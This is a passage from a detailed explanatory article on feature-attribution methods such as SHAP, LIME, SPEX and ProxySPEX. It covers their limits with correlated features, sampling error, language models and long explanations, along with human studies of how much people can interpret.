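For example, take $x^2 - x$ and a baseline in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. At $x = 1$ the slope is +1, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The score is still −0.75, because the output is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.75.

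### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases. In each case they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They used these records to check whether the scores could be used to tell if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

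SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, the gradient (the model's slope at the case itself) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These three methods examine only the neighbourhood of the case. They also failed often, and every method was close to guessing on images.

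The experiments used a version of LIME that drew its copies from close around each case. LIME's software does not do this by default for tables, so these good results may not carry over to the default settings.

The test of direction also read the sign and size of each score directly, which can fail even for a linear model. In the earlier linear example, where every £1,000 of income adds half a point and the baseline average is £35,000, an applicant who earns £25,000 scores −5 for income. Read directly, that score suggests that a higher income would lower the output. Dividing −5 by the gap of −10 (in thousands of pounds) gives the correct slope of +0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues used the direct reading because published work uses it, so their results are good evidence against that practice but weaker evidence about what a careful analyst could learn from the same scores. An analyst who can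 run the model can also change the feature and look at the output.

### Correlated features

Suppose the bank's data contain each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from payroll records. The two columns are identical for every past applicant, and the model uses only the form column. As before, every £1,000 of income adds half a point and the baseline average is £35,000. An applicant who earns £50,000 therefore scores 7.5 points above average, and the explanation has to divide those points between the columns.

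The result depends on which of SHAP's two methods the software uses to fill in absent features. The marginal method draws values from everyone in the baseline. When only the payroll income is present, the form income comes from random people, so the output stays at the average and the payroll column scores zero. The conditional method draws the missing form income only from people whose payroll income is also £50,000. They all have £50,000 on the form too, so the output rises by the full 7.5 points as soon as either column is present. Whichever column is added first therefore contributes 7.5 points, and the other contributes nothing.

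| How the software fills in absent features | Income on form | Income on payroll |
|---|---|---|
| From all past applicants (marginal) | 7.5 | 0 |
| From applicants with the same known values (conditional) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only marginal scores, which it calls "interventional", guarantee a zero for a feature that the model ignores. A developer who wants to know what would happen if the payroll data stopped arriving needs these scores. An auditor may instead want to know whether a model that never reads ethnicity still produces outputs that correlate with it, perhaps through postcodes. Conditional scores, which the paper calls "observational", can help with that, provided that nobody takes a high score for ethnicity as proof that the model reads it.

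The marginal version has its own drawback, because it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as an applicant with £50,000 on the form and £20,000 on the payroll. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) lists such unrealistic cases among SHAP's weaknesses. The training data contain nothing like them, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the scores depend on those outputs.

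Correlation also affects rankings of how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that, under one common definition of that contribution, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature. A useless feature that correlates with a useful one can therefore get a nonzero score.

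Causal Shapley values are one attempt at a remedy. They fill in absent features according to what would happen if someone set the known features to their present values. *Null importance* states that a feature then scores zero if changing it has no effect, whichever other features are set. A feature that does have an effect can also score zero, because its contributions to different groups of features can cancel.

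When two features carry much the same information, chance events in training can decide which one the model relies on. One training run may produce a model that uses mainly income, and another an equally accurate model that uses mainly the ratio of debt to income. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking can at once match what each model relies on, stay the same after retraining and always put one of two such features above the other. This is because, if two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them.

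Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining made the feature rankings unstable in 68% of them. SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly, so they do not attribute the instability to it. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, a method that reduced reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. The average suits an analyst who wants to know what information is useful for predicting repayment, but it suits a refused applicant less well because it may not describe the single model that made the decision.

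### Repeated runs and rival methods

Scores can also change when the model stays the same, because LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs of LIME on the same case from a breast cancer dataset ranked even the top three features differently. Querying the model less often is the most effective way to speed up LIME, but *BayLIME* (2020) reports that this makes the inconsistency worse.

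Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that rerunning the same SHAP estimator on the same case could change which feature ranked first, even when the model was confident of its prediction. They found this instability across several datasets and types of model. An improved sampling method did not remove the changes in ranking. Condensing the baseline data into a few clusters made the runs more consistent, but could move the scores away from those computed with the full data. Hwang and colleagues advise treating the output of one run as a single draw from a distribution.

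Much of this variation is ordinary sampling error, and it has remedies. *S-LIME* adds altered copies of the input until the choice of features is stable, and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) provides a way to measure how much repeated explanations differ. But a loan officer who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether a second run would match it.

More samples do not make different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. They used so many samples that sampling error should have mattered little. The results depended on the type of data:

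- **Tables.** One dataset described criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several defendants.
- **Text.** In sentences from news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.
- **Images.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between their scores for segments of the picture. Between the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the correlation was 0.001.

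Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 said they had often met disagreements. One described a loan denial with two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which it counted against it. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In most answers, the practitioners relied on a personal rule of thumb or admitted they had no way to decide.

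Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. For the model $x^2 - x$, the gradient is +1 and the SHAP score is −0.75, and both are correct because they measure different things. The agreement on images fits this explanation, since LIME and Kernel SHAP both removed the same ready-made segments. But this helps only people who know what they want to measure before they choose a method. Someone who runs several methods and picks the most convenient result learns little about the model. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

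### The logic-based criticism

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues test impact scores against a strict definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Changing an irrelevant feature cannot change the prediction while such a set stays fixed.

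*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B.

| A | B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. The output is always 1 when A is 1, so A is sufficient on its own and B is irrelevant. The average output over the four rows is 0.75. Fixing A raises the average to 1, fixing B raises it to 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. A therefore adds 0.25 if fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if fixed second, while B adds 0.5 if fixed first and nothing if fixed second. Averaging over the two orders gives A a score of zero and B, the irrelevant feature, a score of 0.25.

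Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, counted how often an irrelevant feature gets a higher score than a relevant one. They checked every function that turns four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer, except the two that always give the same answer, for a total of 65,534. In 62% of these functions, it happened for at least one input. Each function has 16 possible inputs, however, and by their counts it happened in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in 1.9% of the functions and under 0.2% of the pairs.

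These percentages do not estimate how often the scores mislead in practice, because most of the 65,534 functions are arbitrary patterns of yes and no, unlike anything a bank would train. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the scores can mislead with any number of yes-or-no variables, and Létoffé and colleagues construct models with smooth numerical inputs and outputs that have the same fault.

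In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. Later papers in the same line of work, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), make the narrower claim that the problem lies in the quantity SHAP divides among the features. They keep Shapley's rule for dividing it, but replace the average output for a group of features with 1 if the group guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the example above, A then scores 1 and B scores 0.

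The corrected scores are never negative and are no longer in the units of the model's output, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. If the output is a number, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Because checking every possible input is impractical for complex models, the software checks only a sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from the corrected scores with those from SHAP, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same top features in the same order. The average similarity was 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises and 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The two kinds of score measure different things, but the comparison does not show which one helps people more.

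SHAP's defenders can reply that its scores in the two-feature example are correct as averages. Someone who learns only that B is 1 should expect a higher output than before, and A's two effects cancel. The criticism applies most strongly to people who call the scores "importance" and expect a zero to mean that a feature played no part. Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence, that SHAP has tens of thousands of citations and is used in leading journals, and they answer that popularity cannot establish rigour.

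### Scores read as facts about the world

Some of those citations come from research that uses the scores for a purpose they were not designed to serve. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cite SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. Some claimed that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others named the factors that matter most. One paper presented its SHAP scores as guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer.

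Impact scores support a conclusion about the real world only if the model captures the real relationship and the scores describe the model in the way the researcher assumes. The heart attack data used by Salih and colleagues illustrate how the first condition can fail. They trained four types of model on the same ten features from 1,500 people, and the models had similar accuracy. SHAP ranked body mass index third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. Body mass index cannot be both a leading and a negligible risk factor in the same population, so the rankings reflect the models as well as the disease.

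Ragodos and colleagues examined the whole chain using simulated data in which they had set the true effects. They kept these effects linear, reasoning that a method that fails on simple relationships is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. They then trained accurate models and checked whether the scores had the right signs, order and top features. SHAP and LIME typically failed, sometimes even on the signs, and did worse as the number of features grew. The scores still didn't match the true effects when the features were independent of each other and the model had all the relevant ones.

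With SHAP, the problem arises mainly because each score combines the effect of a feature with the distance between the person's value and the average. This is also why the low earner got a score of −5 for income. Two people can therefore have scores with opposite signs for a feature that affects them both in the same way. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each score by the distance from the average, and they also got better results by averaging explanations over several accurate models. Changing some of LIME's settings improved its results too. None of these measures removed the problem completely.

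SHAP and LIME are meant to explain models, so not all of this is a fair criticism of them. Their scores can still suggest relationships worth investigating, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend them for that, as long as researchers test the resulting hypotheses by other means. If debt comes first in a bank's global ranking, the bank has learned something about its model, but it would have to study its customers to find out whether lower debt would make them more likely to repay.

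## What happens to the calculation as the number of variables grows?

Adding features to a model lengthens the list of impact scores and soon makes the exact calculation infeasible. If only the number of parameters grows, the list stays the same length but may describe less of what the model does.

### More parameters

If the bank replaces its model with a neural network that has a billion parameters but uses the same 20 features of each applicant, the explanation still consists of a constant and 20 scores. There are still 1,048,576 groups of features to test, though each output takes longer to compute.

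If a model adds up separate effects, those 21 numbers reproduce its output for every group. Interactions between features prevent this, and a model with more parameters can contain more interactions. To measure the loss, we can predict each group's output by adding up the scores of its features, then calculate the R² of these predictions (the share of the variation they account for). In the three-feature loan example, R² is 86% for the equally weighted linear fit but 63% for the SHAP scores, which have to match the outputs for the empty group and the full group exactly.

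The loss can be much greater for language models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP scores can have an R² below zero, which means that guessing the average output every time would be more accurate. This is a harsh test, since SHAP is meant to divide up one prediction. But the result means that nobody should use the scores to predict what the model would do with half the text missing.

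A model with more parameters can compute more complicated functions, but it doesn't necessarily do so. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP, a version of SHAP, on three sizes of the same coding model. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each programming prompt and measured that sentence's share of the total score, which should be close to zero. When the model wrote code, the average share was 1.1% with 3 billion parameters, 2.1% with 7 billion and 1.0% with 32 billion. This narrow test gives no sign that the scores get worse merely because the model is larger.

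Researchers can also treat a model's internal parts as the features. Butler and colleagues did this with 96 attention heads, components that control which parts of a text a language model draws on at each step. They switched off random groups of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. At 1.7 seconds per run, this took about two and a half hours. The model has 1,024 such heads and 8 billion parameters, so nobody could score each parameter this way.

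### More features

The table shows how many groups of features an exact Shapley calculation needs, and how many pairs and triples could interact.

| Features | All groups | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 500 billion | about 1.7 × 10^17 |

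A computer that produces 1,000 outputs a second would need 17 minutes for 20 features and far longer than the age of the universe for 100. Tree SHAP avoids this growth by using the structure of decision trees, so it doesn't help with a language model.

The number of interactions grows more slowly than the number of groups, but it also becomes unmanageable. With n features, the number of interactions among *d* of them grows roughly as n^d. For a million features, storing one four-byte number per pair would take two terabytes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 features. Someone explaining a long text therefore had to use scores that ignore interactions, because calculating the interactions would have taken too long.

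### Sampling and its error

The usual way out is to estimate each score from a sample. One method draws random orders in which to add the features and averages each feature's contributions. In the loan example, high income adds 5, 10, 10, 20, 27 or 27 points, depending on the order. These contributions have a standard deviation σ of 8.7 points. If we average over T random orders, the typical error of the estimate is

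$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The true score is 16.5. With four orders, the typical error is 4.3 points, and with 100 orders it is 0.9. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

More features make the calculation harder, even though their number doesn't appear in this formula. Each order requires one model run per feature added, so a single order of a million features takes about a million runs. The scores also shrink as the number of features grows. If a million pixels share 22 points, the average score is 0.000022, so the estimates must be extremely precise to tell one pixel from another.

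Kernel SHAP samples groups of features instead of orders. Its default sample is two groups per feature plus 2,048, which comes to 2,002,048 groups for a million features. At one output per second, explaining a single prediction would take 23 days. If the software fills in absent features from 100 past cases, the calculation requires about 200 million outputs and would take more than six years. Running enough copies of the model at once to produce 1,000 outputs a second would shorten this to a little over two days.

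Even then, the result may not be accurate. With a million features, there are two million groups in which exactly one feature is present or exactly one is absent. A sample of the default size could cover those and only 2,048 others, so it would contain very little information about interactions that appear when about half the features are present.

People who explain language models often settle for small samples because every output takes a lot of computation. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP scores for language models that read up to 21 financial features. They used the SHAP library's permutation method with only four feature orders per case. They estimated that this took 440 model runs per case, against 2,205 for Kernel SHAP. The difference may be larger, since Kernel SHAP's default sample would take 10,450 runs with their five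 reference cases. But four orders leave a lot of error in any single explanation. Much of that error averages out when looking for patterns across 250 cases per dataset, as AlMarri and colleagues did, but not when a loan officer has only one applicant.

### What language models add

Shapley's rule needs a number for every group of features. The bank's model produces one, but a language model produces text, so someone has to decide what to measure:

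- **The probability of one token.** For a true-or-false question, Kang and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of "True" and "False".
- **The probability of the whole original reply.** They also measured how likely the model was to produce its original reply after they had removed parts of the prompt.
- **Similarity to the original reply.** Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, let the model write a new reply to each altered prompt and compared its meaning with that of the original.
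- **How often a given answer appears.** Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, request ten replies to each altered prompt and count the share that contain, say, "no".

The choice affects how to read the scores. Under the similarity measure, a word scores highly if removing it changes the reply a lot. The score doesn't measure whether the word made the reply better or worse.

Replies also vary between runs, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Naudot and colleagues show that this can break local accuracy, the rule that the scores add up to the total. Suppose a prompt has two features, A and B. Half the output for A alone counts towards A's score, and half counts against B's. These halves cancel if the output is the same in both calculations. If the model gives 0.6 when calculating A's score and 0.8 when calculating B's, the scores sum to 0.1 less than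 they should.

Storing the reply for each group and reusing it restores the total and reduces the number of model runs from n × 2^n to 2^n, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. But the stored reply may be unusual, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging ten replies per group gives a steadier result but brings the number of runs back to 10,240.

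Random variation also weakens the rule that an irrelevant feature scores zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that the rule holds if adding the feature never changes the measured output. With random replies, the output will often change even when the feature is irrelevant, so a small score may be only noise.

Removing words can also change a text's meaning or make it unnatural. Without "never", "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If we delete half the words at random, we usually get fragments unlike anything a person would write. The model's outputs for such fragments may be arbitrary, much like a bank model's outputs for applicants who could not exist.

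Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, reduce this problem by replacing phrases with neutral ones. They call the results baseline Shapley values because the replacements all come from a single reference text. In one example, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rates the sentiment of a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. It rates the reference sentence, about a financial statement for the year, at −0.04. The method attributes 0.95 of the difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". When "stable" replaces "strong" in the original sentence, "stable" receives 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34, because "stable" means little until the reader knows what is stable. Some sentences that mix original and reference phrases are still awkward, such as one in which the company "reported strong financial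 statement".

Chen and Guo argue that these scores suit finance because the scores match what experts expect. They prove that a phrase's score cannot be negative if the phrase never lowers the output compared with its neutral replacement, whatever the other phrases are. They also prove that one phrase scores at least as high as another if it always produces a higher output in the same place. These results are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns small changes around a feature's present value. The results are also modest, because the score is an average of the effects of exactly these replacements and must be positive if all the effects are. The proofs give no guarantee when a phrase raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. Chen and Guo also show that we cannot compare the score of one feature in one model with the score of a different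 feature in another.

### Fewer features or fewer groups

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to treat several words as one feature. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, FeatureSHAP divides a prompt of 200 tokens into 8 features, which reduces the number of possible combinations from about 10^60 to 256. It uses a language model to split written instructions into meaningful pieces and a program to split code into statements.

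When an irrelevant sentence was added to the prompt, FeatureSHAP gave it between 1.0% and 4.9% of the total score on average, against 16% to 19% for scores assigned at random. The test favours the method somewhat, because Vitale and colleagues kept only the cases in which the extra sentence left the model's output exactly the same. Removing it from the full prompt therefore could not change the output, and it could gain credit only from prompts with other pieces missing. The result also doesn't show that FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant pieces correctly. In a survey of 37 people, the median rating for both faithfulness and usefulness was 4 out of 5, but the participants could judge only whether the scores matched their own view of what mattered.

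CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users choose which pieces of text to score. In their example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences roughly located the evidence the model used. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of their sentences, and a measure of faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

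Four experts compared CafGa explanations, which used human groupings, with explanations from two automatic tools, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They preferred CafGa's in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. This is a small test of preference, and an explanation that people like may still be wrong about the model. MExGen scores large units such as paragraphs and then divides up only the highest-scoring one. Boyle and colleagues note that it can therefore miss an important phrase inside a paragraph with a low overall score.

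Some documents are already divided into sections that can serve as features. American companies, for example, describe their main risks in an annual filing, under five headings on average. With one feature per heading, an exact calculation takes only 2^5 = 32 model runs. Chen and Guo applied this method to the 2022 filing of Silicon Valley Bank, which has six headings and needs 64 runs. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to rate the risk from 0 to 10, repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the scores. The model rated the bank's risk at 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of those points, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and each of the other four headings for about 1 or less.

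The bank collapsed in March 2023, and Chen and Guo take the scores as evidence that the method picked out the right risks, but there are several reasons to doubt this. ChatGPT 5.2 came out long after the collapse, so its rating may reflect hindsight as well as the text. It also gave a 10 to Wells Fargo, which did not collapse. Because a further risk cannot raise a rating that is already at the top of the scale, the scores partly reflect how the headings share that limit. Chen and Guo blame the collapse largely on rising interest rates and sudden withdrawals, yet credit risks ranked first. The narrow confidence interval for credit risks, from 3.92 to 4.15, measures only how much the result varied between runs.

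Larger pieces hide whatever happens inside them, and the scores depend on where someone drew the boundaries. Naudot and colleagues suggest keeping the features small and testing fewer combinations. Their method moves a window along the text and tests only combinations of the features inside it, while everything outside stays in place. For ten features and a window of three, it tests about 64 combinations instead of 1,024.

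To see the possible drawback in the loan example, suppose the features are in the order income, debt, late payment, and the window covers two at a time.

| Method | High income | Low debt | Late payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 16.5 | 14 | −8.5 | 22 |
| Window of two features | 16 | 18.5 | −9 | 25.5 |

Debt now ranks above income, and the scores no longer sum to 22. Ordering the features differently would change the scores. Naudot and colleagues tested a window of three on lists of four to ten symptoms, from which a language model suggested a diagnosis. The window method's agreement with the full Shapley calculation was more stable than when they removed one symptom at a time, but less stable than with the stored-reply version. Even ten symptoms make a very short text, and a window of three cannot detect an interaction between the first and last lines of a contract.

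### Searching for the few strong interactions

If only a few interactions matter, it may be possible to find them without testing them all. SPEX and ProxySPEX both rely on this. They write the model's output for any group S as a sum, with one term for every possible group T:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap S|} F(T)$$

A term counts as it stands if S contains an even number of T's members, and with its sign reversed if the number is odd. The loan model has eight terms:

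| Group T | F(T) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.25 |
| Income | −7.75 |
| Debt | −6.5 |
| Late payment | 4.75 |
| Income and debt | 4 |
| Income and late payment | 0.25 |
| Debt and late payment | 1.5 |
| All three | −1.5 |

The constant and the three single-feature terms account for 86% of the variation in the model's outputs. Adding the term for income and debt raises this to 97%, and the other three terms hardly matter. The Shapley values follow directly from the terms:

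$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For high income, this gives −2 × (−7.75 − 1.5/3) = 16.5, as before. A method that finds the large terms can therefore both identify the important interactions and approximate the SHAP scores.

SPEX finds strong interactions by choosing which words to hide according to an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. The "message" is the list of features in a strong interaction, and the weaker interactions are the noise. Kang and colleagues used SPEX on texts of about 1,000 words. For long texts, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each feature a single score. By their formula, an input with 1,000 features takes roughly 40,000 model runs.

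SPEX found interactions that single scores don't show. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although both words are usually negative. SPEX assigns the positive effect to the pair. In another case, the answer to a question depended on 3 of 128 sentences, and SPEX identified those three as the strongest three-way interaction.

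Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini, now an old model, a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP showed that the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed it most strongly towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Together these words suggest the original problem, and Kang and colleagues think the model may have been answering that one. The explanation supports this idea but doesn't prove it. A developer could test it by describing the same situation in other words.

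ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs, or about 2,000 instead of about 20,000 for 100 features. The total time fell by less, to a third for one model and a fifth for another. Butler and colleagues noticed that strong interactions among several features in a language model usually come with strong interactions among smaller sets of the same features. When they took the strongest interactions and left out one feature at a time, more than 80% of the smaller groups were also among the strongest. Gradient boosting learns this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains a gradient boosting model to imitate the language model's outputs for altered versions of one text, and then reads the interactions from the trees.

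Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, a linear fit with one weight per feature. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate on average, and it kept improving with more data after the lasso had stopped. Kang and colleagues describe ContextCite, a method for finding which parts of a supplied text a language model used in its reply, as also relying on the lasso. Such a method can show that two passages each mattered, but not that the reply depended on having both together.

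SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if a strong interaction comes without smaller ones. ProxySPEX also explains an imitation of the model, so its results are only as good as the imitation. In two of the tests, about 200 terms were enough to reproduce the outputs well, but that is a lot for a person to read. Long texts still require many model runs. In their most thorough tests, Butler and colleagues used 8n log₂ n runs for n features, or about 28,000 for a 400-word review. Even at a quarter of that rate, a million features would take about 40 million runs.

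### Asking the model instead

Researchers can also ask a language model which features matter to its prediction. This takes one question instead of thousands of runs. AlMarri and colleagues compared such answers with SHAP scores for four open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed professional licences. They asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then used the SHAP scores to work out whether the model's output actually rose or fell with that feature.

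| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%. The disagreements included some of the most important features. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to the names of the features, since a word like "profit" sounds positive however the model uses the number.

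The study is weaker evidence about whether models can report their own reasoning. The question was about a feature's impact on the task in general, so a model could answer it from knowledge of finance without considering its own predictions. The models also predicted poorly, averaging between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may do better.

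Vitale and colleagues got a more favourable result when they asked one model to explain another's output. They inserted a piece of an unrelated prompt into each programming task and asked GPT-5 mini to divide the credit for the output among the pieces. On average, it gave the irrelevant piece between 1.4% and 3.1% of the credit, about the same as FeatureSHAP's 0.9% to 3.5%. But a reader can tell that an instruction about binary search doesn't belong in a task about text without knowing anything about the model that wrote the code. FeatureSHAP's scores come from changing the prompt and observing what that model does, so they could also reveal that the model relied on something no reader would expect.

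## How much of an explanation can a person check?

The length of an explanation limits how much of it anyone can use. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they warned that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can reasonably expect a user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight.

Reading a million scores at one a second takes more than 11 days without a break. Reading a chart of the 20 largest takes 20 seconds, but the share of the total it covers depends on how the scores are spread. If all million features contribute equally, the top 20 account for 0.002% of the total. If the second-largest score is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on, the top 20 account for 25%. A chart should therefore show how much it leaves out. SHAP's waterfall plot combines the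 omitted scores into a single bar, but positive and negative scores cancel within it, so a short bar doesn't mean that the omitted features had little effect.

A complete list of features is too long for a person to find the problem in, and a short list may leave out the feature that matters. Ranking features by score helps only if the dangerous ones have large scores. Suppose a bank's model uses 500 features, and one of them, the branch where the person applied, stands in for ethnicity. If the branch moves predictions by 1 percentage point and ten other features move them by 3 or more, a top-ten chart won't show it. Yet that 1 point can decide the outcome for applicants whose predictions are close to the 70% the bank requires.

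Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K, the number of features LIME shows, could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a fixed K and left the question to later work. Several experiments have since tested how much people can handle.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, so its coefficients explained it completely. It used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Those who had the model saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and for typical apartments the two versions of the model gave the same rounded price, so differences in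 behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, and another 252 estimated the prices without a model. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

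Seeing the coefficients also made people less likely to notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload caused participants to overlook the unusual apartment while they were busy with the coefficients.

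The other two experiments support this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the coefficients then did no harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Anchoring could also have contributed to the effect in the first two experiments, because participants had just written down their guess of the model's price. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

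The experiments compared only models with two features and models with eight, so they don't show where between those numbers the difficulty starts. The eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have confused people regardless of how many features there were.

### What makes a longer explanation harder

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of making an explanation more complicated. The explanations were sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether a difference in the alien's situation would change it. The table shows how much each addition slowed correct answers.

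| Addition to the rules | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Only new concepts had a clearly significant effect for both meals and medicines. In a loan explanation, a new concept could be "financial stress", defined as high debt or two late payments and then used in other rules. Such names shorten the rules, but participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules included the full definition each time. Replacing 20 features with a few named groups may therefore save less effort than one would expect from the shorter list.

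None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty made participants slower instead, because they had been told to put accuracy before speed. This is encouraging for longer explanations, but the longest one tested had only ten lines plus any definitions. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those may have been rushing to get paid, but the results still describe people who had already shown that they could use such rules.

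People gave more wrong answers, and usually took longer, when asked about a change in the alien's situation than when asked to make a simple prediction. A refused loan applicant who asks what would have changed the decision is asking the same kind of question.

### Can people predict the model?

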